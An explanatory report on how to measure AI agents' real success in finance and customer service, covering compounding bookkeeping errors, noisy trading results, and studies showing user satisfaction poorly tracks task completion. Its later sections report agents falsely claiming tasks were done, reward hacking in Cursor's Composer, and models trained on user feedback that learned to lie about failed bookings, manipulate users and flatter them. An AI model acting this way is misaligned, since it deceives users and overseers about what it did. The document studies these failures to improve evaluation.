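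The forced entries did more damage than an unexplained gap would have, because the invented transactions made the account look finished and hid where an accountant needed to look. The share of accounts reconciled is therefore weak evidence of success when the agent being judged can also write the entries.

An agent that closes most months correctly can still leave the books wrong at the end of a year. If an agent has a 95% chance of closing each month without a new mistake, and nobody repairs the mistakes it makes, the chance that the books are right after 12 months is 0.95¹², or 54%.

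The models in AccountingBench are now more than a year old, and newer ones do better on separate accounting tasks. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 workflows such as classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. The best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, reported in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), Grok came first, but no model scored above 85%. Digits, another accounting software company, reports that leading models now categorise transactions as accurately as people. Both companies sell the kind of extra software that they argue models need around them.

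Tests made of separate tasks can't show whether mistakes build up. The FinBalance benchmark comes closer to showing this because a model has to turn source documents into entries and combine them into a balance sheet. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that the balance sheets models presented often differed from the ones calculated from their own entries. Any company can check its agent for this without an answer key by recalculating the totals from the entries. This check would catch a balance sheet that the entries don't support, but not the shop's double-counted sale, because that mistake is in the entries themselves.

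### Assistants for bank customers

Banks usually describe their assistants by how many people use them. Bank of America said in August 2025 that its assistant, Erica, had passed three billion interactions since 2018 and was handling about 58 million a month. A year earlier, the bank had said that more than 98% of clients got the answers they needed from Erica, in 44 seconds on average.

Erica was not built on a large language model at the time, and much of its work was simple, such as finding a past transaction or warning of a low balance. A 98% success rate is plausible for such requests. But if the bank counts clients as helped because they didn't go on to contact staff, the figure measures containment. If the rate also applies to interactions, even a true 98% would leave more than a million a month without the right answer. The harm would depend on the request, since failing someone who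 is reporting a stolen card is worse than failing someone who wants a branch's opening hours.

Banks also have legal duties that a shop may not. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that chatbots could give wrong information, trap customers in loops with no way to reach a person, and fail to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge or using another legal right.

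Suppose the customer from the double-charge case paid by debit card and writes to the bank's assistant, "This shop has taken my money twice." The assistant explains how pending payments work, and the customer leaves. The conversation counts as contained, and a language model grading it might rate the answer helpful. But under US rules on electronic payments, a bank generally has to investigate when a customer reports an error. It normally has ten business days, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Success means the bank opened an investigation, finished it on time and corrected any error it found. The bank can check all of this in its own records.

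Customers can also lose their rights because of the assistant's failure. They generally have 60 days from the bank statement to report an error. If the bank never logged the conversation as a dispute, a customer who returns after three months may have trouble proving that they reported the error in time.

Since July 2023, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including in the support they provide. Firms must also monitor whether customers get those outcomes, and a containment rate alone isn't enough to do that.

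Firms also have to look for groups of customers who get worse results, which an average can hide. Suppose an assistant solves the problem for 95% of 9,000 customers but only 50% of another 1,000, who are recently bereaved or in financial difficulty. The overall rate is 90.5%. If the first group's rate rose to 97% and the second's fell to 40%, the overall rate would rise to 91.3%, even though the assistant was helping fewer of the customers who need it most.

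Regulators have not yet turned these principles into a standard measure of success for AI assistants. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer protection rules apply to AI. The CFPB's report was a warning and created no new rule, but the duty to investigate errors comes from older law and applies whether a person or a program receives the complaint.

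### Investing: why a good year proves little

An investment agent's returns are easy to measure, but it is harder to tell how much of them came from skill rather than from luck or risk-taking. An agent that borrows heavily to buy shares will do very well in a rising market but may lose everything if prices fall.

The Sharpe ratio adjusts the return for risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average annual return − return on a safe asset) ÷ volatility

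Volatility is the standard deviation of annual returns, a measure of how widely they vary. If an agent earns 19% a year, safe government bonds pay 4% and volatility is 15%, the Sharpe ratio is (19 − 4) ÷ 15, or 1, which most investors would consider good.

The estimate is very imprecise, however. Over T years, the average return has a standard error of about volatility ÷ √T. Dividing by volatility, as the Sharpe ratio does, gives

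standard error of the Sharpe ratio ≈ 1 ÷ √T

This assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and recorded often, for example daily. After one year, a measured ratio of 1 has a standard error of about 1 and a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 3. It takes almost four years for the interval to exclude zero. Distinguishing an agent with a ratio of 1 from one with a ratio of 0.5 takes about 31 years if their returns are independent of each other.

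More frequent trading data doesn't solve the problem, because the precision of the average return depends on the length of the period measured.

Many researchers therefore test agents on past data, which gives them decades of returns at once. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight agents beat both the bank's rules-based model and the traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. But a language model's training data may include what happened next. If that data covers the crash of March 2020, the model's decision to sell shares in February 2020 isn't evidence of foresight. Researchers can also try many versions of an agent on the same history, and the best of them will look good partly by chance.

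A live trial removes the first problem, because nobody knows the future prices. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues had AI agents trade currencies from April 2026. According to HKU (the University of Hong Kong), the ten agents traded at the same time, each with US$100,000 and the same tools, borrowing limits and live market data. This makes the comparison fair, but the trial could still be too short.

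If ten agents with no skill trade independently, with an average return of zero and an annual volatility of 20%, chance alone would typically put the best one up about 22% after six months and the worst down about 22%. Over a full year, each has a 16% chance of a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten reaches it. The winner is likely to look more impressive in a trial with more agents.

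An earlier contest, Alpha Arena, was even shorter. The company Nof1 ran it in October and November 2025, and six models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, while GPT-5 lost about 63%. Over 17 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.6, so the winner's return is almost no evidence of lasting skill. GPT-5's loss is also little evidence of how well it predicts prices, but losing most of its money in under three weeks shows that it took risks few clients would accept.

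Firms can judge a trading agent's risk control much sooner than its returns. Within weeks, they can check whether the agent stayed within its loss limits, placed the trades it intended and reported its positions correctly. These checks can rule out an unsafe agent, but they don't show that an agent will make money.

### Failures that surface months later

The shop may discover its double-counted sale only when an auditor examines the year-end accounts. A tax authority may question a misclassified payment even later. A buyer may learn that a valuation used the wrong revenue figure only after the deal has closed. When the next statement arrives, a bank customer may notice that nobody investigated their complaint.

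Because of these delays, a monthly success rate is too high when the company first calculates it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments every month and gets 40 wrong. Staff find 10 of the mistakes by the end of the month, 25 within three months and all 40 within a year.

| When the company calculates the rate | Mistakes found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of the month | 10 | 99% |
| Three months later | 25 | 97.5% |
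| A year later | 40 | 96% |

If the company updates the figures for past months as it finds mistakes, its dashboard will show about 96% for a month a year ago and 99% for the latest one. The agent will seem to be improving even though its error rate hasn't changed. If the company never updates them, every month will show 99%, and the other 30 mistakes will never appear in the rate.

The company can avoid the false trend by comparing months at the same age, for example by calculating each month's rate exactly 90 days after the month ends. It can also estimate the mistakes it hasn't found yet:

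true error rate ≈ error rate found so far ÷ share of mistakes usually found by this age

If a company has found errors in 1% of a month's payments by the end of that month, and it usually finds a quarter of all mistakes by then, the true rate is about 1% ÷ 0.25, or 4%. Insurers use a similar method to estimate claims that customers haven't reported yet. The method works only if the company has older months for which it has found nearly all the mistakes, and if it finds new mistakes as quickly as it found old ones. A new agent may make different mistakes from the staff or software it replaced, and some of those could take longer to find.

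## Whether satisfied users had their task done

Researchers have compared satisfaction with task success since the 1990s, when dialogue agents were telephone systems that read out train times. People in those experiments tended to be more satisfied when the agent gave them the right answer. In a recent test of customer service agents, however, the agents failed at the task as often in conversations that people rated satisfactory as in the others. The studies differ in several ways, but whether the person giving the rating could see the outcome probably matters a good deal.

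### PARADISE: satisfaction as success minus costs

In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a single performance score for spoken dialogue agents. It rises with task success and falls with the costs of the conversation, such as its length:

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

κ measures task success, each c is a cost, and α and the w's are weights. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To find the weights, researchers ask users how satisfied they were, then fit a linear regression that predicts their answers from task success and the costs.

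Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for two agents that look up trains. Agent A confirms each detail with a yes-or-no question. Agent B confirms details in passing, for example by naming the two cities when it asks for a departure time. In 100 conversations with each agent, 79.5% of the details come out right with A and 59% with B. Chance alone would produce 7.9%, so correcting for it gives

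κ for A = (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

κ for B = (0.590 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Agent A is more successful than agent B but more tedious. In a smaller invented sample of 16 users, conversations with A contain an average of 27 utterances that repair misunderstandings, compared with about 10 for B. Average satisfaction is 2 for A and 3.5 for B. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so A's performance score is −0.44 and B's is 0.44.

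That difference isn't statistically significant, and invented data can't show what callers want. But the example shows that when the weights come from satisfaction, an agent can get more journeys wrong and still get the better score. A caller who rates the agent before going to the station doesn't yet know that the train time was wrong.

#### What later regressions found

In 1999 Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, applied the method to TOOT, a telephone system for train times. Twenty people carried out four tasks each. Every task had exactly one correct train, and callers reported the times they had obtained, so the researchers could check success separately from satisfaction. The best-fitting formula was

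satisfaction = 0.45 × N(speech recognition) + 0.33 × N(task success) − 0.14 × N(time taken)

These three measures explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Speech recognition had the largest weight, partly because the survey asked callers whether the system had understood them. Success was 80% when callers could change how TOOT ran the conversation and 55% when they could not. Average satisfaction was also higher with this option, at 31.6 compared with 26.7 on a scale from 8 to 40.

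*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011) reports that research using PARADISE has always found task completion to be a major predictor of satisfaction. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, an early study of an agent that read out email, is an exception. It found no significant effect of task success, because users completed 33 of the 36 tasks. When an agent nearly always succeeds, there are too few failures for a regression to detect their effect on satisfaction, even if that effect is large.

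The regression weights don't always carry over to other users, either. Deriu and colleagues describe a later study of 544 conversations with three systems, in which the regression explained about half the variation in satisfaction. When the researchers fitted it to novices and applied it to experienced users of one system, it explained only 4%.

### GAUGE: how often satisfactory conversations had failed

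A company that receives a five-star rating wants to know how likely it is that the task failed anyway. The satisfaction–success gap answers this:

satisfaction–success gap = satisfactory runs in which the task failed ÷ all satisfactory runs

The share of satisfied users whose task failed should be compared with the failure rate across all runs. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks and satisfaction is unrelated to success, 10% of satisfied users will have a failed task. A good rating is evidence of success only if the share among satisfied users is lower than the overall failure rate.

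In September 2026 Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon published GAUGE, which measures this gap. Three people read the same 150 tau2-bench conversations, which the benchmark had already scored as passed or failed. They saw only the messages a customer would see and rated each conversation from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a combined rating of 5 or more as satisfactory.

| Panel's rating | Task done | Task failed | Share that failed |
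|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Lower | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

A satisfactory rating therefore did not indicate that the task had succeeded, though with only 40 satisfactory conversations, a difference of up to about 18 points could have been missed by chance. Across the whole rating scale, which gives a more precise estimate, the correlation between rating and success was −0.15 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.30 to 0.01), so a strong positive link in this sample is very unlikely.

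The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. On each measure, 56% to 64% of the highly rated conversations had failed.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to the same purple shirt. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, but it had left a pending order unchanged. The panel gave a rating of 5.5.

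#### The judge that saw the tool calls

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models judge conversations as a supervisor would. They gave these judges the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and instructed them to put company policy and solving the task first. The researchers ran 25 agents, built on models from six companies, through about 3,700 conversations. The agents failed the task in 40.2% of all conversations and in 20.0% of those that the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted.

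The 57.5% and 20.0% figures come from different sets of conversations, so the judge didn't reduce the gap from one to the other. Of the panel's own 150 conversations, the judge accepted 63, and 47.6% of those had failed. That is lower than the overall failure rate of 57.3%, but with only 63 conversations the difference could be chance. The judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though its input included the tool calls.

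The comparison also doesn't show that models are better than people at spotting failures, because the panel was told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and couldn't see the tool calls. A fairer test would give people and models the same information and ask both whether the agent had completed the task.

The researchers did test a model under conditions closer to the panel's. It read only the visible messages and rated them as an ordinary shopper would. On the large set, 32.7% of the conversations it rated satisfactory had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations, so its ratings there were only weakly related to success. It gave one version of Qwen3-32B an average rating of 5.60 and GPT-5.4 an average of 5.56, although Qwen completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77%.

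Even the judge with full access had difficulty choosing between similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it preferred the less successful one 31% of the time (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%). For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1% of the time. It also favoured Claude models by about 0.75 points out of 7 relative to GPT-5.5's scores.

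#### A deliberately broken agent

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 12 different settings to see whether ratings would reveal an agent known to be broken. In four versions, limits on steps, errors or reply length stopped the agent before it could finish.

| Version of the agent | Tasks done | Judge's average | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions | 62–68% | 4.07–4.50 | 3.24–4.67 |
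| Stopped after six steps | 0% | 2.70 | 4.64 |
| Three other broken versions | 0–20% | 1.65–2.38 | 2.69–3.12 |

The version that stopped after six steps never completed a task. In retail, for example, the agent has to verify the customer, find the order, change it and confirm the change, and this version ran out of steps before finishing. But its messages were helpful up to that point, and the panel gave only one of the other 11 versions a higher average score.

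Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction stays nearly flat as the agent gets worse. Their averages are more mixed, because the other three broken versions received the panel's three lowest ratings. People noticed the faults that disrupted the conversation and missed the one that left each message intact, which makes sense because replies that break off in the middle probably look wrong to anyone. Each average rests on only about a dozen of the 150 conversations.

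A program can detect this kind of breakdown just by recording whether each conversation ended normally. But this check would miss most other failures, since 96.5% of failed conversations among the 25 agents in the larger test ended normally.

#### Results by domain

The gap was 24.1% in retail conversations and 62.1% in airline conversations. The airline figure, and apparently the retail figure, came from the imitation shopper, so neither shows how the human panel would have rated the two domains.

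The airline tasks in which customers ask for a forbidden change may explain part of the difference. An agent that makes the change pleases the customer but fails the task, while one that refuses passes. This could also explain why the panel's ratings had a slightly negative correlation with success. In such cases satisfied customers did get what they wanted, even though the agent broke the airline's rules.

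GAUGE also includes mathematics tutoring conversations from SimulatorArena, which people rated for satisfaction. Of the 31 conversations that received at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) were mathematically wrong. In one that received 10 out of 10, the problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor confirmed an answer of 165, but the correct answer is 11 × 10 × 3, or 330.

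This finding partly supports the customer service result by showing that people can be very pleased with a wrong answer, especially when they rely on the tutor to tell them whether it is right. But the researchers compared the 38.7% with a 20% limit they considered lenient, instead of with the failure rate of all 50 graded conversations, so the finding doesn't show whether satisfaction was unrelated to success.

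#### How far the 57.5% applies

The 57.5% is not an estimate of how many satisfied customers a real shop has failed. The panel read other people's conversations and had no money at stake, so nobody had a reason to check whether a refund had arrived. The sample was also stratified, with the researchers choosing the mix of conversations instead of taking them in their natural proportions, and it included broken agents. An agent that fails far fewer tasks will have a much smaller gap, even if its users' ratings are just as uninformative.

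Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with people while keeping the agent and the success rule the same. According to a summary in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took part, and the simulated customers were wordier, more polite and quicker to give all the details than the people were. That politeness could make a failed conversation look more pleasant than it would be with a real customer.

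Bodhwani and colleagues tested whether their result depended on which model played the customer. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the imitation shopper's gap in retail (the share of satisfactory conversations that had failed) rose from 52.9% to 69.8%. The overall failure rate also rose, from 68% to 79%. With both models, most satisfactory conversations had failed, but less often than average, which again suggests that satisfaction and task success are weakly linked rather than unrelated.

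### PersonaCUABench: the user's request and the written task

GAUGE takes the benchmark's definition of success as given. Li and colleagues tested how well such a definition matches what different people ask for. They gave nine models 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser. 38 tasks required finding information, and 36 required taking an action, such as booking a place to stay or sending a job offer.

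Each agent received every task in five versions, one in the benchmark's original wording and four written by a language model playing different personas. The 44 personas were experts, older adults, young adults and busy professionals. The model playing the persona also answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. With nine models, this made 3,330 runs.

Average task completion, measured against the original task, fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas' wording. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. Completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults' requests, at 0.402.

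The researchers looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the original request:

- In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got something wrong.
- In 17.1%, the only requirements it missed were ones the user had never mentioned.
- In 11.2%, it stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to.
- In 9.7%, it stopped before the final step on its own.
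- In 2.1%, it ignored something the user had mentioned.

Most of the losses are therefore real mistakes, except where the agent stopped because the user had asked it to. In one hiring task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent correctly prepared the offer and left it unsent, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

Neither giving GPT-6 Astra the user's profile nor forcing it to ask a question before acting reversed the drop in task completion. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

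#### What changed when users saw the result

After each action task, the simulated user rated the result based on the agent's final message and the open browser tabs. For tasks that change a website, the user then saw what had actually changed and rated the result again. For failed actions, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39, and the share that users believed the agent had completed fell from 56% to 27%.

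Part of this fall comes from the design of the test. The simulated user could still see the original instruction, which called for the final step, even when it had asked the agent to stop before that step. In the runs where the agent stopped as asked, the rating fell from 3.69 to 1.86. In the other action runs that lost points, the rating fell from 3.25 to 2.42, which is probably a better guide to how much a user learns by checking.

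In those other runs, users also gave higher ratings when the agent's final message misreported what it had done. Their average rating before checking was 3.47, and they believed that 55% of the tasks were done, compared with 3.13 and 41% when the agent reported accurately.

Overall, satisfaction and success were positively linked in this study. A randomly chosen successful action had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one 62% of the time before users checked the website and 76% of the time afterwards, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the GAUGE panel's ratings gave 44%. For information tasks, ratings correlated with completion at 0.59. The result of those tasks is the answer itself, so users can see most of it without checking another system.

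Completing the task didn't guarantee satisfaction either. Among the 646 persona runs that met every requirement, users gave the top rating in 62.7% and a rating of 3 or lower in 25.9%. With the original wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. A persona can add wishes that the benchmark doesn't check, so a run can meet every written requirement and still disappoint the user.

These users were also simulated, and GPT-5.6-terra both played them and graded most of the results. When two people rated a sample of the runs, they matched the simulated user's rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point nearly 80% of the time. The simulated user could also be inconsistent. In the hiring task, two agents stopped before sending the offer, and the same persona rated one 5 and the other 2.

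### Four combinations of satisfaction and success

The two mismatches have different causes.

| | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | The rating and the outcome agree. | Cause: the agent reports success and the user can't see otherwise. Example: the customer with the T-shirt orders thinks both changes went through. |
| User not satisfied | Cause: the correct result isn't what the user wanted. Example: a shop's agent correctly refuses a return on day 40 of a 30-day period. | The rating and the outcome agree. |

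Advani found that agents designed to signal completion falsely claimed to have finished in 75.8% of their failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after investigating very little.

Sometimes the agent itself receives false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on deliberately altered websites. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A user who trusted that confirmation would also think the task was done and be satisfied. Four of the six text-based agents ended almost every altered run by declaring completion, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

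A user can also be unhappy with how the agent worked even though it solved the problem. In the Taobao experiment, customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave lower ratings but didn't come back more often. If few of them had given up, the agent was solving about as many problems as staff did but pleasing fewer people.

Some apparent mismatches between satisfaction and task success are errors in judging whether the task was done. One of Li and colleagues' personas asked for a nearby gym, while the original task named three businesses. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but met none of the task's requirements. In another run, a user was looking for a place for a group to stay, and the original task included sending a message to the group chat. The agent never sent it but still passed, because the program checked only the search criteria. Before treating a mismatch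 as evidence about users, a company should read some of the runs to check that its success rule is right.

### What studies of real customers add

Real customers tend to give higher ratings when their problem appears, from the transcript, to have been solved. In the consumer-goods study by Hong and Potteiger, GPT-4.1 scored the outcome of each conversation separately from the customer's overall satisfaction. Across 385 chats, the outcome score correlated with the customer's own rating at about 0.65.

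However, GPT-4.1 scored the outcome from the conversation alone, so it would have counted a false promise of a refund as a good result. Its outcome score also correlated closely with its scores for the agent and for overall satisfaction, so all three may reflect one general impression of the conversation.

Potteiger found many customers who don't fit neatly into the table. On the fundraising platform, the largest group was people the model classified as satisfied but who were still reporting a problem the company could fix. For example, an agent might solve a donor's problem by quickly explaining a confusing form, which pleases the donor, but the form will keep confusing other donors until the company fixes it.

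In the T-Tech experiment by Stoianov and colleagues, experts found far fewer errors in the new agent's conversations than in the old bot's, but customers gave the two nearly the same average rating. A company that relied on ratings alone would have missed a large improvement. But many of the errors were irrelevant questions or actions, which don't necessarily leave a customer's problem unsolved.

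The clearest positive link between satisfaction and an outcome that researchers had checked comes from Litman and Pan's study, but its callers were AT&T summer employees looking up trains they didn't intend to catch. None of the studies of real customers compares each person's rating with a record of what the agent did.

Many companies have the data to make this comparison. A shop could take every refund chat with a survey answer and check whether the refund was issued. Suppose the refund is missing in 6% of the chats rated 4 or 5. If it is also missing in 7% of the chats with lower ratings, ratings barely help predict whether a customer got the money. If it is missing in 40% of them, a low rating is a useful warning, but the shop still owes refunds to 6% of the customers who gave high ratings.

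## What happens when the score becomes the target

A shop can use ratings to describe its agent, for example by comparing them with refund records. Companies also use scores to choose between versions of an agent and to train new ones, and these uses change what a high score means. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

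### How the gap opens

Suppose an agent has ten steps for each refund request. It can spend a step on the refund itself, such as finding the payment or issuing the money, or on reassuring the customer that everything is in order. Each refund step solves 20% of the cases that are still unsolved. Each reassurance step convinces 40% of the remaining customers whose problem is unsolved that the agent has solved it. Customers give a good rating if the agent has solved their problem or if they believe it has. With x steps on the refund,

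share solved = 1 − 0.8^x

share satisfied = 1 − 0.8^x × 0.6^(10 − x)

| Steps on the refund | Steps on reassurance | Satisfied | Solved | Satisfaction–success gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.0% | 83.2% | 11% |
| 6 | 4 | 96.6% | 73.8% | 24% |
| 4 | 6 | 98.1% | 59.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | 98.9% | 36.0% | 64% |
| 0 | 10 | 99.4% | 0% | 100% |

The shop can move down this table without anyone intending it:

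1. At first, every version of the agent spends all ten steps on the refund, and the versions differ only in skill. The highest-rated version is also the best, so the shop has good reason to trust the ratings.
2. A new version happens to spend two steps on reassurance. Satisfaction rises to 94%, and the shop keeps this version although it solves fewer problems.
3. The shop tries variations on the new version and again keeps the one with the highest ratings, which reassures customers even more.

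Training does the same thing through many small adjustments. A vendor paid per resolution also does this if it keeps whichever version of its agent earns the most.

The trade-off gets worse further down the table. The first step raises satisfaction by 4.7 points and lowers solved problems by 6.1 points, while the last raises satisfaction by half a point and lowers solved problems by 36. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which optimising a proxy that omits something important can cause large losses in what was omitted for tiny gains in the proxy. A real shop would hear complaints long before the last row, but in the second or third it might notice only that the score was rising.

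The result depends on reassurance raising the score more than work does. If customers checked their accounts before rating, and each reassurance step convinced only 10% of them, the agent would score highest by spending all ten steps on the refund.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general result, adapting a 1991 theory about employees by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. They assume that an agent has limited effort and that the evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. The agent then behaves as if each aspect had this weight:

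measured aspect: λ × weight in the score + (1 − λ) × true importance

unmeasured aspect: (1 − λ) × true importance

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the agent optimizes for the score instead of the real goal. If two aspects matter equally, only one is measured, and all the weights are 1, then at λ = 0.5 the agent gives the measured aspect a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality on each aspect grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured aspect, although an even split would be best.

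Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse because an agent can misuse them in combination. Five tools form 10 possible pairs, and 20 tools form 190. But one check of the final database can cover many of those pairs, so evaluation needn't fall behind as fast as the number of pairs grows.

Researchers also distinguish several ways in which a target can fail. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four, from work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

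- **Regressional:** choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck, as with the best of ten unskilled trading agents.
- **Extremal:** a link that holds for ordinary scores breaks at extreme ones. Quick replies may please customers, but the very quickest may come from agents that look nothing up.
- **Causal:** someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as surveying only customers who say the agent helped.
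- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal looks for the gap and exploits it.

### When user reactions are the training signal

#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

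OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That assessment was early, and OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed.

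Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reactions.

That A/B test was a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on such a test whether or not it has become more helpful. The problem became clear only after two days of monitoring the released model. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

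#### False booking confirmations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested how such training could affect an agent with tools. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.

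Users tended to give a bad rating when the agent mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, the same kind of false claim as in the double-charge case. At other times it tried to talk the user out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed.

In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An average across all users would barely show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it. The researchers found it by having another model label conversations from the training settings.

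They also tried filtering the training data to remove conversations that a second model classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the agent learned to steer people away from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

The experiment shows that models can learn harmful behaviour in training when ratings reward it. It doesn't show how often real users' ratings reward it, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The models are also much older and smaller than today's leading ones.

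#### Cursor's coding agent

The code editor company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways Composer had learned to avoid a bad score without doing better work.

The first arose because Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. If success earned 1 point and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. A discarded run would count as 0, so breaking the call would give a higher average score whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, the same correction that Yano and colleagues made to tau-bench.

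In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to recognise as a fault, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. Cursor noticed through monitoring that edits had become much rarer, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and each trick effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible when a coding agent stops writing code, but less plausible when an agent falsely confirms a booking, because the traveller might not find out until they reach the airport.

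### Answers that people like but that serve them badly

Real people can also prefer answers that make their judgement worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. These are the estimated effects of endorsement, on scales from 1 to 7:

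| What participants reported | Effect of endorsement |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The other two experiments give clearer evidence of harm, because participants imagined themselves in situations where online readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. They still rated the endorsing answers higher, and the effects on their judgement were larger. But the experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, and didn't include a neutral answer for comparison.

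One experiment also attributed the same answer to a person for some participants and to an AI for others. Participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought it came from a person. This supports Gonzalez's claim that people rate AI more harshly, at least for personal advice. The label did not clearly change how much the endorsement swayed them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real use of Anthropic's Claude. They used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and to flag those that could weaken a person's own judgement by supporting false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

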